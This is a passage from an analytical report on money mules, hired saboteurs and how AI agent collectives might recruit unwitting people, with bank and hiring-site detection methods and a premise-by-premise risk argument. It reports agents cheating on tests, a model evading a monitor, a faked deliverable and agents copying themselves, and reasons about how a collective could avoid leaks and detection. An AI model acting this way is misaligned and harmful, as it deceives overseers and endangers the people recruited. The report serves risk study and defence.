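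Shared causes like this make leaks come in bursts. If half of all projects use a cover story that nobody doubts and half use one that gives each worker a 4% chance of reporting, the average is still 2%, but the chance that a project produces at least one report falls from 64% to about 44%. Projects with the bad story have an 87% chance of at least one report and average two. An organiser with one good story is therefore safer than the simple calculation implies, but may lose every worker within a week if that story appears in a newspaper.

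A report also matters only if it reaches someone who can connect it to the other pieces. If one report in ten does, a 2% chance of reporting becomes a 0.2% chance of a report that matters, and the total chance is back to about 10%.

Unwitting people can also accidentally expose a project. A mule who knows the money is stolen has a reason to keep quiet, but someone who thinks they have an ordinary job may chat about it at dinner, as Josh did when he asked his parents about a transfer.

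### Saboteurs hired by messaging app

The closest human counterpart to an AI coordinator is probably the Russian handler who hires strangers online. European governments expelled hundreds of suspected Russian intelligence officers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia's services began relying more on people they recruited through apps such as Telegram. The recruits are often young, short of money and new to this kind of work.

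The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 12 Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press, using a broader definition that included cyberattacks and propaganda, had listed 59 incidents by March 2025. These counts depend on what officials discover and choose to blame on Russia. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) notes more generally that nobody can survey a covert network directly, so its apparent shape partly reflects how outsiders observed it. Recruits who got away, or whose fires passed for accidents, are missing from the record.

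The cases that reached court show that people in the same operation can know very different amounts about it. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl organised the attack remotely. He had been in touch on Telegram with an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, and knew whom he was working for. The men who started the fire knew that it was arson, but they didn't need to know about Russia's involvement to do it. A jury convicted three of them and acquitted the driver. A judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

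The handler had poor control over the operation. After the fire, whoever ran the Telegram account complained that the group had acted without approval and that better coordination would have led to more damage. Someone who hires strangers through other strangers can't easily make them wait for approval.

Other recruits started with smaller jobs. In December 2023 a Polish court convicted 14 people from a network that began with tasks such as putting up leaflets and moved on to placing cameras along railway lines used to supply Ukraine. In Lithuania, prosecutors said two young Ukrainians had been offered €10,000 and a BMW to set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024. Few people could mistake that for an innocent errand, so most known saboteurs were not unwitting in the way Linda the translator was. More often, they didn't know about the client, the wider plan or the danger to themselves.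 In March 2025 a bomb killed a 17-year-old in Ivano-Frankivsk, Ukraine. Ukraine's security service said Russian handlers had recruited him and a friend to plant it and then set it off remotely while the two were carrying it.

Investigators mostly caught the recruits through ordinary police work. In the Leyton case they had security camera footage, the car, and the messages on Earl's phone. The handlers were usually in Russia, where European police could not reach them, so arresting recruits stopped particular attacks but not the recruitment. The arrests may have made recruitment harder, but the number of attacks recorded in 2024 suggests that it was still easy enough.

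### When the coordinator is an AI agent

An AI agent would share the handler's main advantage, since nobody can arrest it. A prosecutor also can't offer it immunity for testifying against the others involved, which is how the government broke the electrical conspiracy. But its owner can still go to prison, and most owners, unlike Russia's handlers, have no state to protect them.

An agent can also be copied, so if somebody shuts it down, a second copy can carry on from the first one's notes, as later agents did in the July incident. In a human cell, the members may lose their only contact with everyone else when the police arrest the head. Agents can also hold fifty conversations at once, which makes the star structure much more practical, since a human coordinating fifty errands would be exhausted and easy to notice.

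Copies share their weaknesses, however. If one copy tells a story that makes a worker suspicious, the others will probably tell similar stories to other workers. Leaks therefore come in bursts, as in the calculation with the bad cover story. A company that detects misuse of its model can also cut off all the copies that depend on it at once.

The agent's written records are the bigger weakness. A human organiser can memorise ten names and refuse to talk. An agent that runs a project for months needs a record of who has been asked to do what, and anyone who obtains that record can read it without the agent's cooperation. In the model's terms, a star network with an agent at the centre looks very safe as long as investigators find only the workers, but its secrecy drops to zero if they get the record. Deleting the record would protect the workers' names, but the agent would lose information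 it needs, such as who has the key to the workshop. The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency therefore applies even to a collective with only one agent.

Dividing the notes among several agents, so that each knows only a few workers, would bring back the problems of human cells. The agent that hires the electrician would have to ask another agent which machines are coming, and somebody might find any such message and use it to link the two agents.

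An agent also leaves records with other companies. Hiring sites keep its postings, messaging services know which account contacted whom, and payment companies can see one payer sending money to fifty people who have never met. A human handler leaves many of the same traces but can sometimes pay in cash or meet a recruit in person, while an agent has to do everything through somebody's system. Copying the agent doesn't copy its accounts. If a bank freezes one, the replacement usually has to be in a real person's name, which adds another person who might talk.

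## Detection methods and how well they worked

A money mule's payments usually look ordinary when viewed one at a time. A sum about the size of a monthly salary arrives, part of it leaves the same day, and the account holder withdraws some cash, as millions of honest customers do. To find mules, or people who run errands for a group of AI agents, an investigator has to examine how large numbers of small records relate to one another, without accusing too many innocent people.

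### How banks find mule accounts

Most banks still rely largely on fixed rules that raise an alert when a payment or a total passes a limit. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues explain in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (2025) that such rules often check each pair of accounts separately, so they can miss a network in which no single pair stands out. Their method also looks at who an account's counterparties deal with.

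*Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) describes two kinds of clue that a single payment doesn't contain. Mules who work for the same gang may be connected by paying the same people, living at the same address or sharing a postal code. The timing of payments is also a clue, because a mule's account may be quiet, receive a burst of money, send out a matching burst and go quiet again. Neither clue proves anything by itself, since flatmates also share an address and a student's account may be quiet until a grant arrives.

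The study tested how well a program could detect mule accounts from these clues, using five years of records from the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, a subsidiary of India's central bank. The data included 94,063 usable accounts, and investigators had confirmed 2.6% of them as mules.

Ahmad and Deodhar turned a bank's existing tables into a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Each row became a point, and each reference from one row to another became a link. A payment is linked to its account and to the other party, and an account is linked to its holder, branch, address and postal code. Two accounts at the same address are therefore only two links apart, even if their holders have never paid each other.

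The program gives each point a numerical description and updates it three times, each time using the descriptions of the linked points. An account's description then reflects things up to three links away, such as the other accounts at its address and other people's payments to the same counterparty. Finally, the program converts the description into a probability that the account is a mule.

An investigation leaves traces in a bank's records, such as a freeze on the account, and a program could score very well just by detecting them. Ahmad and Deodhar therefore removed the columns that record what happened after an investigation and hid everything dated on or after the day the bank flagged the account.

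The final test used 14,110 held-out accounts, including 373 confirmed mules. The program flagged 405 accounts, 337 of them correctly, which gave it a recall (the share of mules it found) of 90% and a precision (the share of its alerts that were right) of 83%. It wrongly flagged 68 of the 13,737 other accounts, a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

For comparison, three simpler programs received 58 summary figures about each account, such as the number and size of its payments, but no information about connected accounts. The best of them found 222 mules with 58 false alarms. Connections therefore seem to help mainly by revealing mules that otherwise look normal. A small team that could check only 100 accounts would still have done better with the best simple program, which had 99 mules among its 100 most suspicious accounts, compared with 92 for the graph program. Among the top 500, the graph program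 had 340 mules, compared with about 280 for the simple programs.

Ahmad and Deodhar think the graph program's advantage most likely comes from shared identifiers and the order of events, but they did not test their effects separately. Letting the program examine more of the network around each account improved its results by about as much as its lead over the simpler programs, so a bank that cut back on computing might see little benefit over those programs.

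The test also doesn't show whether the program would catch mules in time. The program assessed each mule using records up to the day before the bank flagged the account, and by then the stolen money may have been gone for weeks. The 90% figure also excludes mules whom nobody discovered. The data label them as innocent, so the program was trained to treat their behaviour as normal.

### Why rare cases are hard to find

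The 83% precision depends heavily on how common mules are. About 1 account in 38 was a mule in the Indian data, but the share among all of a bank's customers is probably much lower. Ahmad and Deodhar mention a study of a Norwegian bank in which the share was well under 1%. The table shows what would happen if the program screened a million accounts with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

| Share of accounts that are mules | Mules found | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
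|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 23,478 | 4,821 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 903 | 4,945 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 4,950 | 2% |

The program is equally good in every row. The number of innocent accounts it flags hardly changes, because nearly all the accounts are innocent anyway, but there are far fewer mules to find. To get back to 83% precision when 0.1% of accounts are mules, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.02%. (The true figures may be slightly better than this, since some of the 68 "innocent" accounts in the test could have belonged to undiscovered mules.)

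People who work unwittingly for AI agents are probably much rarer than money mules, so even a very accurate program for finding them would mostly flag people who have nothing to do with AI agents.

A second check greatly improves precision. Suppose that 0.1% of accounts are mules and a bank phones every customer the program flags. If the calls clear 90% of the innocent customers and mistakenly clear 10% of the mules, 813 mules and about 495 innocent customers remain flagged, and precision rises from 15% to 62%. The bank has to make nearly 6,000 calls to achieve this.

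Banks often rank cases and check only as many as their staff can manage. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC. A program scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and three analysts check about 100. The analysts confirmed 89% of the program's alerts as money mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. The improvement is large, though the program had been running for only a month and this was not a controlled trial.

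The 89% is a poor guide to how many mules the bank missed. Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 82%, but only among cases that somebody had reviewed. If 1% of 25,000 weekly cases were mules, there would be 250 mules a week, and a team that checks 100 cases a week could find at most 40% of them, however good the program was.

Some alerts came early enough to help with prevention. Analysts said accounts with suspicious features but little money often began to receive suspicious payments within a few weeks, so the bank could watch them in the meantime.

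A program trained at one bank may not work well at another. At OCBC, a customer's age was the most influential of the 280 facts the program used, and it rated older customers as riskier. In Britain, by contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that people under 30 made up 57% of muling cases in the first half of the year. Using age may also be unfair, because an honest pensioner in Singapore is more likely to be suspected than an honest 40-year-old who uses their account in the same way. Zhang and colleagues left out gender and ethnicity, and say age and country need regular review.

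### What police operations achieve

Announcements of police operations tend not to distinguish clearly between finding an account and preventing a crime. The largest regular operation is the European Money Mule Action, which Europol runs with other police forces and banks. Its seventh edition identified more than 18,000 mules (European Banking Federation, 2021). The European Banking Federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* give results for the next two editions. *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part in the latest* (2023), from the Spanish banking association AEB, gives the savings for 2023.

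| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Reported savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | €67.5 million in losses prevented |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | €17.5 million kept from being laundered |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | €32 million in losses prevented (estimate) |

Unlike the numbers of mules and arrests, the savings depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The 2022 figure also measures something different from the other two, because victims may already have lost the money that police stop criminals from laundering. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the 2023 operation prevented about €3,000 in losses per mule. The lasting effect was smaller if the gangs recruited replacements, or larger if frightened mules across Europe stopped accepting transfers. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether fraud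 fell or mules became more expensive to hire.

Money returned to victims is stronger evidence of a benefit. The Australian Federal Police's *Eighteen Australians arrested, millions in stolen cash returned to victims* reports the arrests and the returned money from Australia's part in the 2023 operation.

These operations also reach only a small part of the problem. Ahmad and Deodhar cite figures showing that India's national registry has circulated more than two million suspected mule accounts to banks. The 2023 operation identified fewer than 11,000 mules across 26 countries. The registry lists accounts that receive money directly from a fraud, which takes much less evidence than identifying the person responsible. In Britain, cases linked to money muling rose by 69% in the first half of 2026, according to *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), published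 by the country's fraud prevention service, Cifas. The increase could mean more mules or better detection, but it isn't evidence that earlier crackdowns solved the problem.

Cooperation between one bank and the police can produce quick results on a smaller scale. In September 2024, a specialist team at Singapore's DBS Bank gave the police information about suspected mules. The Singapore Police Force (2024) announced that officers had arrested three people in a five-day operation, begun investigating 23 others and seized more than $500,000. The suspects had allegedly handed over their logins for Singpass, the national digital identity system, mostly through Telegram or Instagram. The bank could help because the identities were linked to accounts whose payments it could see.

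### Screening job postings

Hiring sites can check a job before anyone does it, which is earlier than banks, which usually have to wait for a payment. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the 303 RentAHuman postings they had collected. The rules checked for signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords and payment outside the site. They flagged 52 postings, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one harmless.

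This result probably overstates how well the rules work. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same postings, so they already knew what the abusive ones looked like. They argue that finishing the labels first prevented circular reasoning. That order kept the rules from influencing most of the labels, but what the researchers learned from labelling could still shape the rules. They also settled two borderline cases as abusive after the rules had flagged them, so not all the labels were final beforehand. A fair test would use postings the researchers had never seen when they wrote the rules.

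The number of correct flags is also uncertain. Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown of abuse by type contains only 33 different postings. If 33 is the right total, at least 19 of the 52 flags were wrong and precision was at most 63%.

Even one false alarm per 252 harmless postings would mean about 40 wrongly blocked jobs on a site with 10,000 harmless postings. A test on old postings also can't show how clients who want to break the rules will respond once a site begins to enforce them.

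The rules mostly caught bulk abuse. One rule, which targeted low-paid jobs with many openings, flagged 35 of the 52 postings. It suited campaigns that pay hundreds of people to follow an Instagram page, but would be of little use for detecting a job that asks one person to collect a key. Each rule also checks postings one at a time, so it can't detect that three harmless errands belong to the same project.

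A site could look for connections between postings, much as the graph program looks for connections between accounts. In the RentAHuman data, for example, one account used three display names for its 20 postings, and the researchers found 55 groups of postings with nearly identical titles. Honest clients also repost jobs and change their names, so a site would have to combine such clues with others. Like a bank, it would also have the problem that the cases it is looking for are rare.

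Social media companies have more experience with paid deception, such as fake followers and reviews. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research by Thomas and colleagues, who found that sellers of ready-made accounts had registered 10% to 20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam. A site that can recognise what those sellers' accounts have in common can remove many of them before anyone uses them. This is more useful than examining each message, because one seller supplies many spammers.

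Paid human work is harder to detect than automated spam. Companies catch many bots because bots behave differently from people, but people paid to follow a page don't show those differences. The evidence of deception is in the payment or the instructions, which the company running the hiring site can see but the social media company may never see. Closing a hiring site may not help for long. Research cited by Mehta and Deshkumar found that anonymous online markets changed in response to police action and reliably reappeared after closures.

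### Warnings and ways out

Banks and websites see only part of the activity, and the intermediary often knows things they don't. A warning can help the intermediary recognise what they have seen. In the Home Office study by Jeffreson and colleagues, 53% of survey respondents had never heard the term "money muling" or didn't know what it meant.

The people Jeffreson and colleagues consulted suggested several ways to improve warnings. One was to show a message in the banking app at the moment of a transfer, when the customer can still cancel it. Another was to stress practical consequences, such as losing a bank account or being unable to get a mortgage, because the idea of a crime felt abstract. Police officers who spoke at universities said students became less interested in money mule offers after hearing that the money might come from human trafficking. The study did not test any of these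 suggestions or impressions. The best result for a warning so far comes from the film about money mules that students watched after a mock recruitment exercise, but only 30 people took part.

Warnings can also help people who have already taken part. A support worker told the researchers that people at community sessions often recognised their own experience, or a relative's, in the description.

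Unlike a general warning, a friend or relative can ask about the actual job, as Josh's parents and Linda's husband could. But not everyone has someone close to talk to. Of the 99 survey respondents who had moved money for someone else or lent their account, 58% had felt lonely or isolated in the past five years. Even those who do may keep quiet out of shame, and a support organisation said that the stigma of falling for a scam makes people reluctant to tell their families.

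People who suspect they are being used need a safe way to stop. The usual official advice, given for example by Luxembourg's Judicial Press and Communications Office (2025), is that anyone who thinks they have been a mule should stop all transactions and contact the police at once. This is sensible, but it requires people to report themselves without knowing what will happen to them. Survey respondents in Britain wanted anonymous ways to get help, partly because they feared blackmail or getting into trouble. Such services already exist, including the charity Crimestoppers, but people have to know about them.

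Mules who went to the police on their own initiative generally found it helpful. Officers advised one on how to return money to a recruiter who had become threatening. Another mule, whom the police contacted after a bank froze their account, found the experience traumatic. This doesn't prove that coming forward leads to better treatment, because the cases differed in other ways. Some of those who came forward had not yet completed a transfer, and some had suffered domestic abuse.

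Police can also send a "cease and desist" notice, which formally warns a suspected mule to stop or risk prosecution. Compliance is voluntary, but the notice may show up in a later enhanced background check requested by an employer. British forces use these notices unevenly, often only when a campaign promotes them. None of the nine mules interviewed had received one. Officers thought the notices worked well for people who had made only one or a few transfers, but Jeffreson and colleagues say a full evaluation is needed to confirm this.

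American authorities use warning letters on a much larger scale. In one annual campaign, the US Department of Justice announced action against more than 3,000 mules, and CyberInsider reports that 2,970 of the actions were letters. In an earlier round, authorities served about 4,670 letters and took civil or administrative action against only 11 people, according to the department. These figures don't measure how many people changed their behaviour.

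Reports that about 80% of American mules stop after receiving a letter don't show how well the letters work, because some would have stopped anyway. A better test would be to send letters to some first-time mules immediately and to others a few weeks later, and compare the two groups in the meantime. This would mean knowingly leaving some accounts in use for those weeks, which a police force might find hard to justify.

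### The harm from closed accounts

People hesitate to report themselves partly because they reasonably fear losing their bank account. One bank told Jeffreson and colleagues that it contacts customers before taking action, but some mules said their bank had closed their account without explanation. One of them had to request their credit file to find out why, and found only the phrase "misuse of facilities".

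An account closure can lead to a Cifas marker, a fraud warning that other member companies can see. One mule with a marker expected it to affect her credit for six years. She couldn't get a credit card or borrow money to replace her windows, and had to stay with a more expensive mortgage lender to avoid a credit check. She thought she would have been homeless if she hadn't already bought her home. In the survey, 9% of those who had moved money or lent their account had trouble opening a new one, and 5% had trouble finding a job or a university place.

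Account closures may also push people towards crime. A support worker knew of a young man who was thought to have become involved in drug dealing after losing his account, which offered a way to earn money without one. This is a single second-hand story, but someone who can't receive wages could plausibly do the same.

All these people had at least moved the money, but an innocent customer could suffer in the same way if a program wrongly flagged them. In the example with 0.1% mules, a bank that closed every flagged account would harm more than five innocent customers for each mule it stopped. Human review reduces this risk, but the reviewer can also be misled. At OCBC, an AI model writes a short explanation of each alert for the analysts, and the models the bank tested sometimes exaggerated the importance of a fact tenfold. The bank therefore leaves the final decision to its analysts and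 regularly reviews the explanations.

### Identifying agents and automated employers

Some proposals would make it easier to tell when an AI agent is behind a job. Mehta and Deshkumar want RentAHuman to label its clients accurately and to show whether each posting came through the website or from a program. The site could do this easily, because its servers already give each client an identifier that shows which route it used. The label would be only a rough guide to whether the client is an AI agent. Mehta and Deshkumar also want warnings on risky types of task, and a rule that clients can't close a job after people have applied unless they pay or formally reject the applicants.

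A broader rule in the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Such a rule would help people who don't want to work for an AI agent, but they still wouldn't know what an errand is for. A dishonest operator could also ignore the rule or have a person post the job. Disclosure will also become a weaker warning sign as more honest businesses let agents do their hiring.

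Identification would go further than disclosure by giving each agent a credential that a website could trace to the person or company responsible for it. This would probably help websites more than workers. A site could see, for example, that the agents arranging the van, the woman's working hours and her spare key all have the same owner, even if they use different names.

Credentials would have some of the same weaknesses as bank accounts. People might lend or sell them, and a new kind of mule could appear who registers as the owner of someone else's agents. A hijacked agent's credential would also point to its innocent owner.

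The strongest objection is about privacy. Records that connect three suspicious errands would also connect everyone's harmless ones, and would show who paid someone to collect a prescription or deliver papers to a divorce lawyer. People hiding from a violent partner may have good reasons to hire help anonymously. As a compromise, each site could give every owner a permanent pseudonym and reveal the real name only under a court order. The site could still connect an owner's jobs, but a project spread over several sites would look like the work of unrelated clients.

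Detection measures would also burden honest workers. Extra identity checks take time, which matters when a job pays $10, and showing a passport to every new site creates more chances for it to be stolen. A worker who insists on knowing what each errand is for may lose the job to someone who doesn't ask. If most warnings are false alarms, workers will learn to ignore them. Checks on clients seem fairer than checks on workers, because the client knows what the job is for.

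### What would still work against an AI collective

The evidence in bank records would probably change least if an AI collective replaced the human organiser. The graph program analyses only accounts and payments, so a mule who forwards stolen money for an agent should look much like one who forwards it for a gang. Shared addresses might become less useful, because an agent can recruit people in many towns instead of one neighbourhood.

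A collective that earned its money honestly would be harder for a bank to recognise. OCBC's program was trained partly on police orders seizing suspected proceeds of crime, and some of its clues are links to customers already under suspicion. If nobody has lost money, there may be no complaint, no seizure and no suspicious customer to link to. There are also few, if any, confirmed cases that could be used to train a program to recognise such a collective's accounts.

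Hiring sites could still detect signs of automation, but those signs would become less informative. Jobs posted seconds apart suggest that a program posted them, but don't show whether its purpose is bad. When almost all automated clients are honest, a site that treats automation as suspicious will mostly annoy honest businesses. Looking for connections between postings is more promising, because even if a collective's agents use different names and writing styles, they may have to pay from the same account or send goods to the same place.

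The people involved would still notice when a story didn't fit the facts. An agent could have given Josh a better excuse for having no products to distribute, but only real products would have made the job match its description. Unwitting workers would also still have their messages to show investigators.

Never meeting the employer is a weaker warning sign than it used to be, because many people with legitimate remote jobs haven't met theirs either. In October 2026, Latvian police detained a courier in his sixties who they said had collected cash from fraud victims for a criminal group. He said a foreign company had offered him the job and that he had never met his employer and dealt with them only remotely, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026). His experience would have been much the same if the employer had been an AI agent.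 If he had asked to meet someone from the company, an agent would have had to refuse, make an excuse or hire a person to play the part, and that person could later have described the arrangement to the police.

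## The argument for catastrophic risk, premise by premise

The Latvian courier's alleged job, carrying cash for a group of fraudsters, was a small part of an ordinary crime. The worst fear about AI agents is that a collective could direct many people like him and cause a catastrophe that none of them knew they were helping with. Six things would have to be true:

1. Some agent collective pursues a seriously harmful goal, whether or not a human gave it that goal.
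2. The collective can pay or persuade people.
3. The goal divides into pieces that look innocent and together are enough to achieve it.
4. Enough people accept the pieces, and few report them.
5. The institutions that could connect the pieces, such as banks and hiring sites, fail to.
6. Unwitting people give the collective something that knowing accomplices, stolen accounts or robots would not.

The first five premises would show that the method can work. Even if they are all true, if the sixth is false, the collective could do the same harm in another way, so protecting unwitting people would prevent little of it.

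Since the method needs all of the first five, someone who finds each of them plausible should still doubt that any particular attempt would succeed. If each had a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 3% of the time. But there may be many attempts. Suppose that 50 collectives already have a harmful goal, and that each has an even chance on each of the next four premises. Any one of them would succeed about 6% of the time, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 96%. (These percentages are only for illustration, and real attempts wouldn't be independent, because banks and police learn from the ones they catch.)

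### Fraud, a single crime and lasting power

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rates scenarios by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The kinds of harm that a collective might do differ on both measures. A fraud usually harms a limited number of people, and a bank can interrupt it by freezing an account. A single serious crime, such as an attack that kills many people, is far more severe but may be over in an hour. Lasting power, in which a collective keeps money, property and helpers that nobody manages to take away, is the most persistent and could become the most severe.

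*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes how AI systems could gain lasting power. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. He imagines AI systems that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and that work together against humanity. In his example, training such a system takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. By comparison, the Navier–Stokes collective had about 10,000 agents.

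Humans could still switch off the data centres, so Karnofsky's systems need a "headquarters", property where they can safely run computers and factories. Human allies would rent or buy it. On paper it would belong to people, so the authorities might find it hard to recognise as the systems' headquarters.

### Premise 1: a harmful goal

A human can supply the goal. Fraudsters have already used software to post jobs on RentAHuman, and the Russian handlers who hire saboteurs through messaging apps could use agents to manage more recruits at once. For fraud and single crimes, the premise doesn't depend on what goals AI systems might have of their own.

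It is much less clear that agents would take up a seriously harmful goal that no human had given them. Karnofsky asks readers to assume this rather than arguing for it. The evidence so far is mostly about agents that break rules to finish a task, which doesn't require malice. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built or studied them, in some cases by following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. In 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported on whether agents could start unauthorised operations inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, often flagrantly, and attributes this to training that rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. An agent trained this way might take extra computing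 power to finish a job, but it would have no obvious reason to keep a secret workshop running for years afterwards.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether the conditions for a disaster occur together. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, ability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores so that a very low score on one would make the result low. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a monitor missed it.

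Models with higher totals failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. Across individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. Some agreement was to be expected because the researchers built the scenarios from the same ingredients as the score. The monitor was also GPT-4.1, a fairly old model that newer ones may fool easily. Ability alone didn't determine the result. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure, apparently because it was better at evading the monitor.

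The best-known objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero, unlike that of nuclear war, and that research could settle the question. They give the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally and stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

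Mythos 5's attack on a software project in July partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AISI caught the behaviour, and the next version of the model almost never repeated it in simulations. But the behaviour came to light a month after Mythos 5's release, and good test results are weaker evidence when newer models more often suspect they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models can deceive their evaluators but treat this as an engineering problem. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, objects to setting aside a category of risks as speculative. That objection seems right about lasting power, because a small chance of something nobody could undo may still deserve attention, but it doesn't make the premise any more likely to be true.

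### Premise 2: money and persuasion

Agents need an income unless someone, such as a fraudster, is paying for them. Income is especially important in what METR called "rogue replication" in 2024, in which agents copy themselves onto computers outside anyone's control and earn enough to keep growing in number. Agents have since attacked outside systems, as in the Hugging Face hack, and left accounts and instructions for later agents, as in AISI's tests. But in both cases, somebody else was paying for the agents' computers.

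The best evidence about whether agents could earn a living is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects range from architecture to audio production. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, says a typical project takes a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with that of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

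When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% (99 projects) for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

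The average project is worth $600. If a collective attempted many such projects and clients paid for 41.3% of them, it would earn about $248 per attempt. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, so a collective with the same spending limit would have at least $98 left per project. That would pay for almost four errands at RentAHuman's median price of $25. The calculation assumes that the projects agents do well are worth as much as the others. It also ignores the clients for the other 59%, who might soon end the business by leaving bad reviews.

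Getting paid is a bigger problem than doing the work. The index gives agents a finished brief and doesn't require them to find clients or have an account that can receive the fee. Clients could pay them in cryptocurrency, but if a freelance site pays only into bank accounts, the collective would again need a person with a legal name. For agents without a human owner, premise 2 may therefore already depend on an intermediary.

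Agents are also less impressive as employees than as freelancers. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. But a collective doesn't need to be a good employee to raise a few thousand dollars, and a dishonest one could sell bad work. In one of the July projects, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and evaluators could catch the fake only by opening the 3D model itself.

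The rest of the premise concerns persuasion. AI models have raised more for a charity than professional canvassers did, though nobody has tested whether they can keep up a false story for months. The premise seems fairly likely to hold for fraud or a single crime, which may take only a few hundred dollars and a short conversation. A collective that seeks lasting power, however, needs dependable income for years. The November results make earning such an income much more plausible than it was in 2025, but they don't show that any group of agents has done so.

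### Premise 3: innocent pieces that add up

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the catastrophe but make one of the best arguments for this premise. They describe a phishing attack, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. Someone has to search social media for employees who have posted personal details, write to them and use the passwords that come back. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, because the plan exists only in the attacker's software, and a human copywriter couldn't tell either.

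They say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself, but this is hard to accept for the last one, because anybody who logs in with a stranger's password knows that something is wrong. The attacker's software can take that step in a purely digital crime, but in a physical crime the person who takes it usually has to be in on the plan or believe an extraordinary story.

The argument also requires that the tasks unwitting people can do be enough to cause a catastrophe. The same two researchers point out in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that biological attacks require materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. Someone with that skill would probably realise what they were making. The killing of Kim Jong-nam comes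 closest to being a counterexample, but even if the two women believed they were filming a prank, somebody else had made or supplied the nerve agent, and that person very probably knew what it was.

Gaining lasting power fits this premise well because most of the steps are ordinary. A collective would need to register companies, rent buildings, buy computers and hire technicians, as honest businesses do every day. Karnofsky suggests that the early stages might look like a few people renting servers to trade on financial markets. No single step has to look criminal, because each may be legal. The harm would come from what the collective eventually did with its position.

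### Premise 4: acceptance and silence

Getting people to accept the tasks is easier than keeping them from reporting the work. RentAHuman's postings drew far more applicants than their clients could use, and reshipping mules worked for a month without pay. But even if each worker is unlikely to report anything, the chance that at least one will grows with the number of workers.

The chances of someone reporting something also add up over time. If each of 50 people had a 2% chance of making a report each year, the chance that all of them would stay silent for five years would be less than 1%. Most reports might lead nowhere, but to hold power for long, a collective has to survive all of them, including those from former workers who have had time to think.

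Workers might also realise what they had helped with only after the harm was done. A worker who forwards one payment may never hear of the fraud it was part of, but a bombing would be widely reported, and a courier might recognise a street or a bag in the coverage. Reporting it then would be too late to prevent the attack but could still help the police. A collective that wanted only to commit that one crime might not care. One that hoped to keep its workshop would lose workers, accounts and perhaps the workshop itself, so it would have to avoid visible harm until it was strong enough to survive the reaction.

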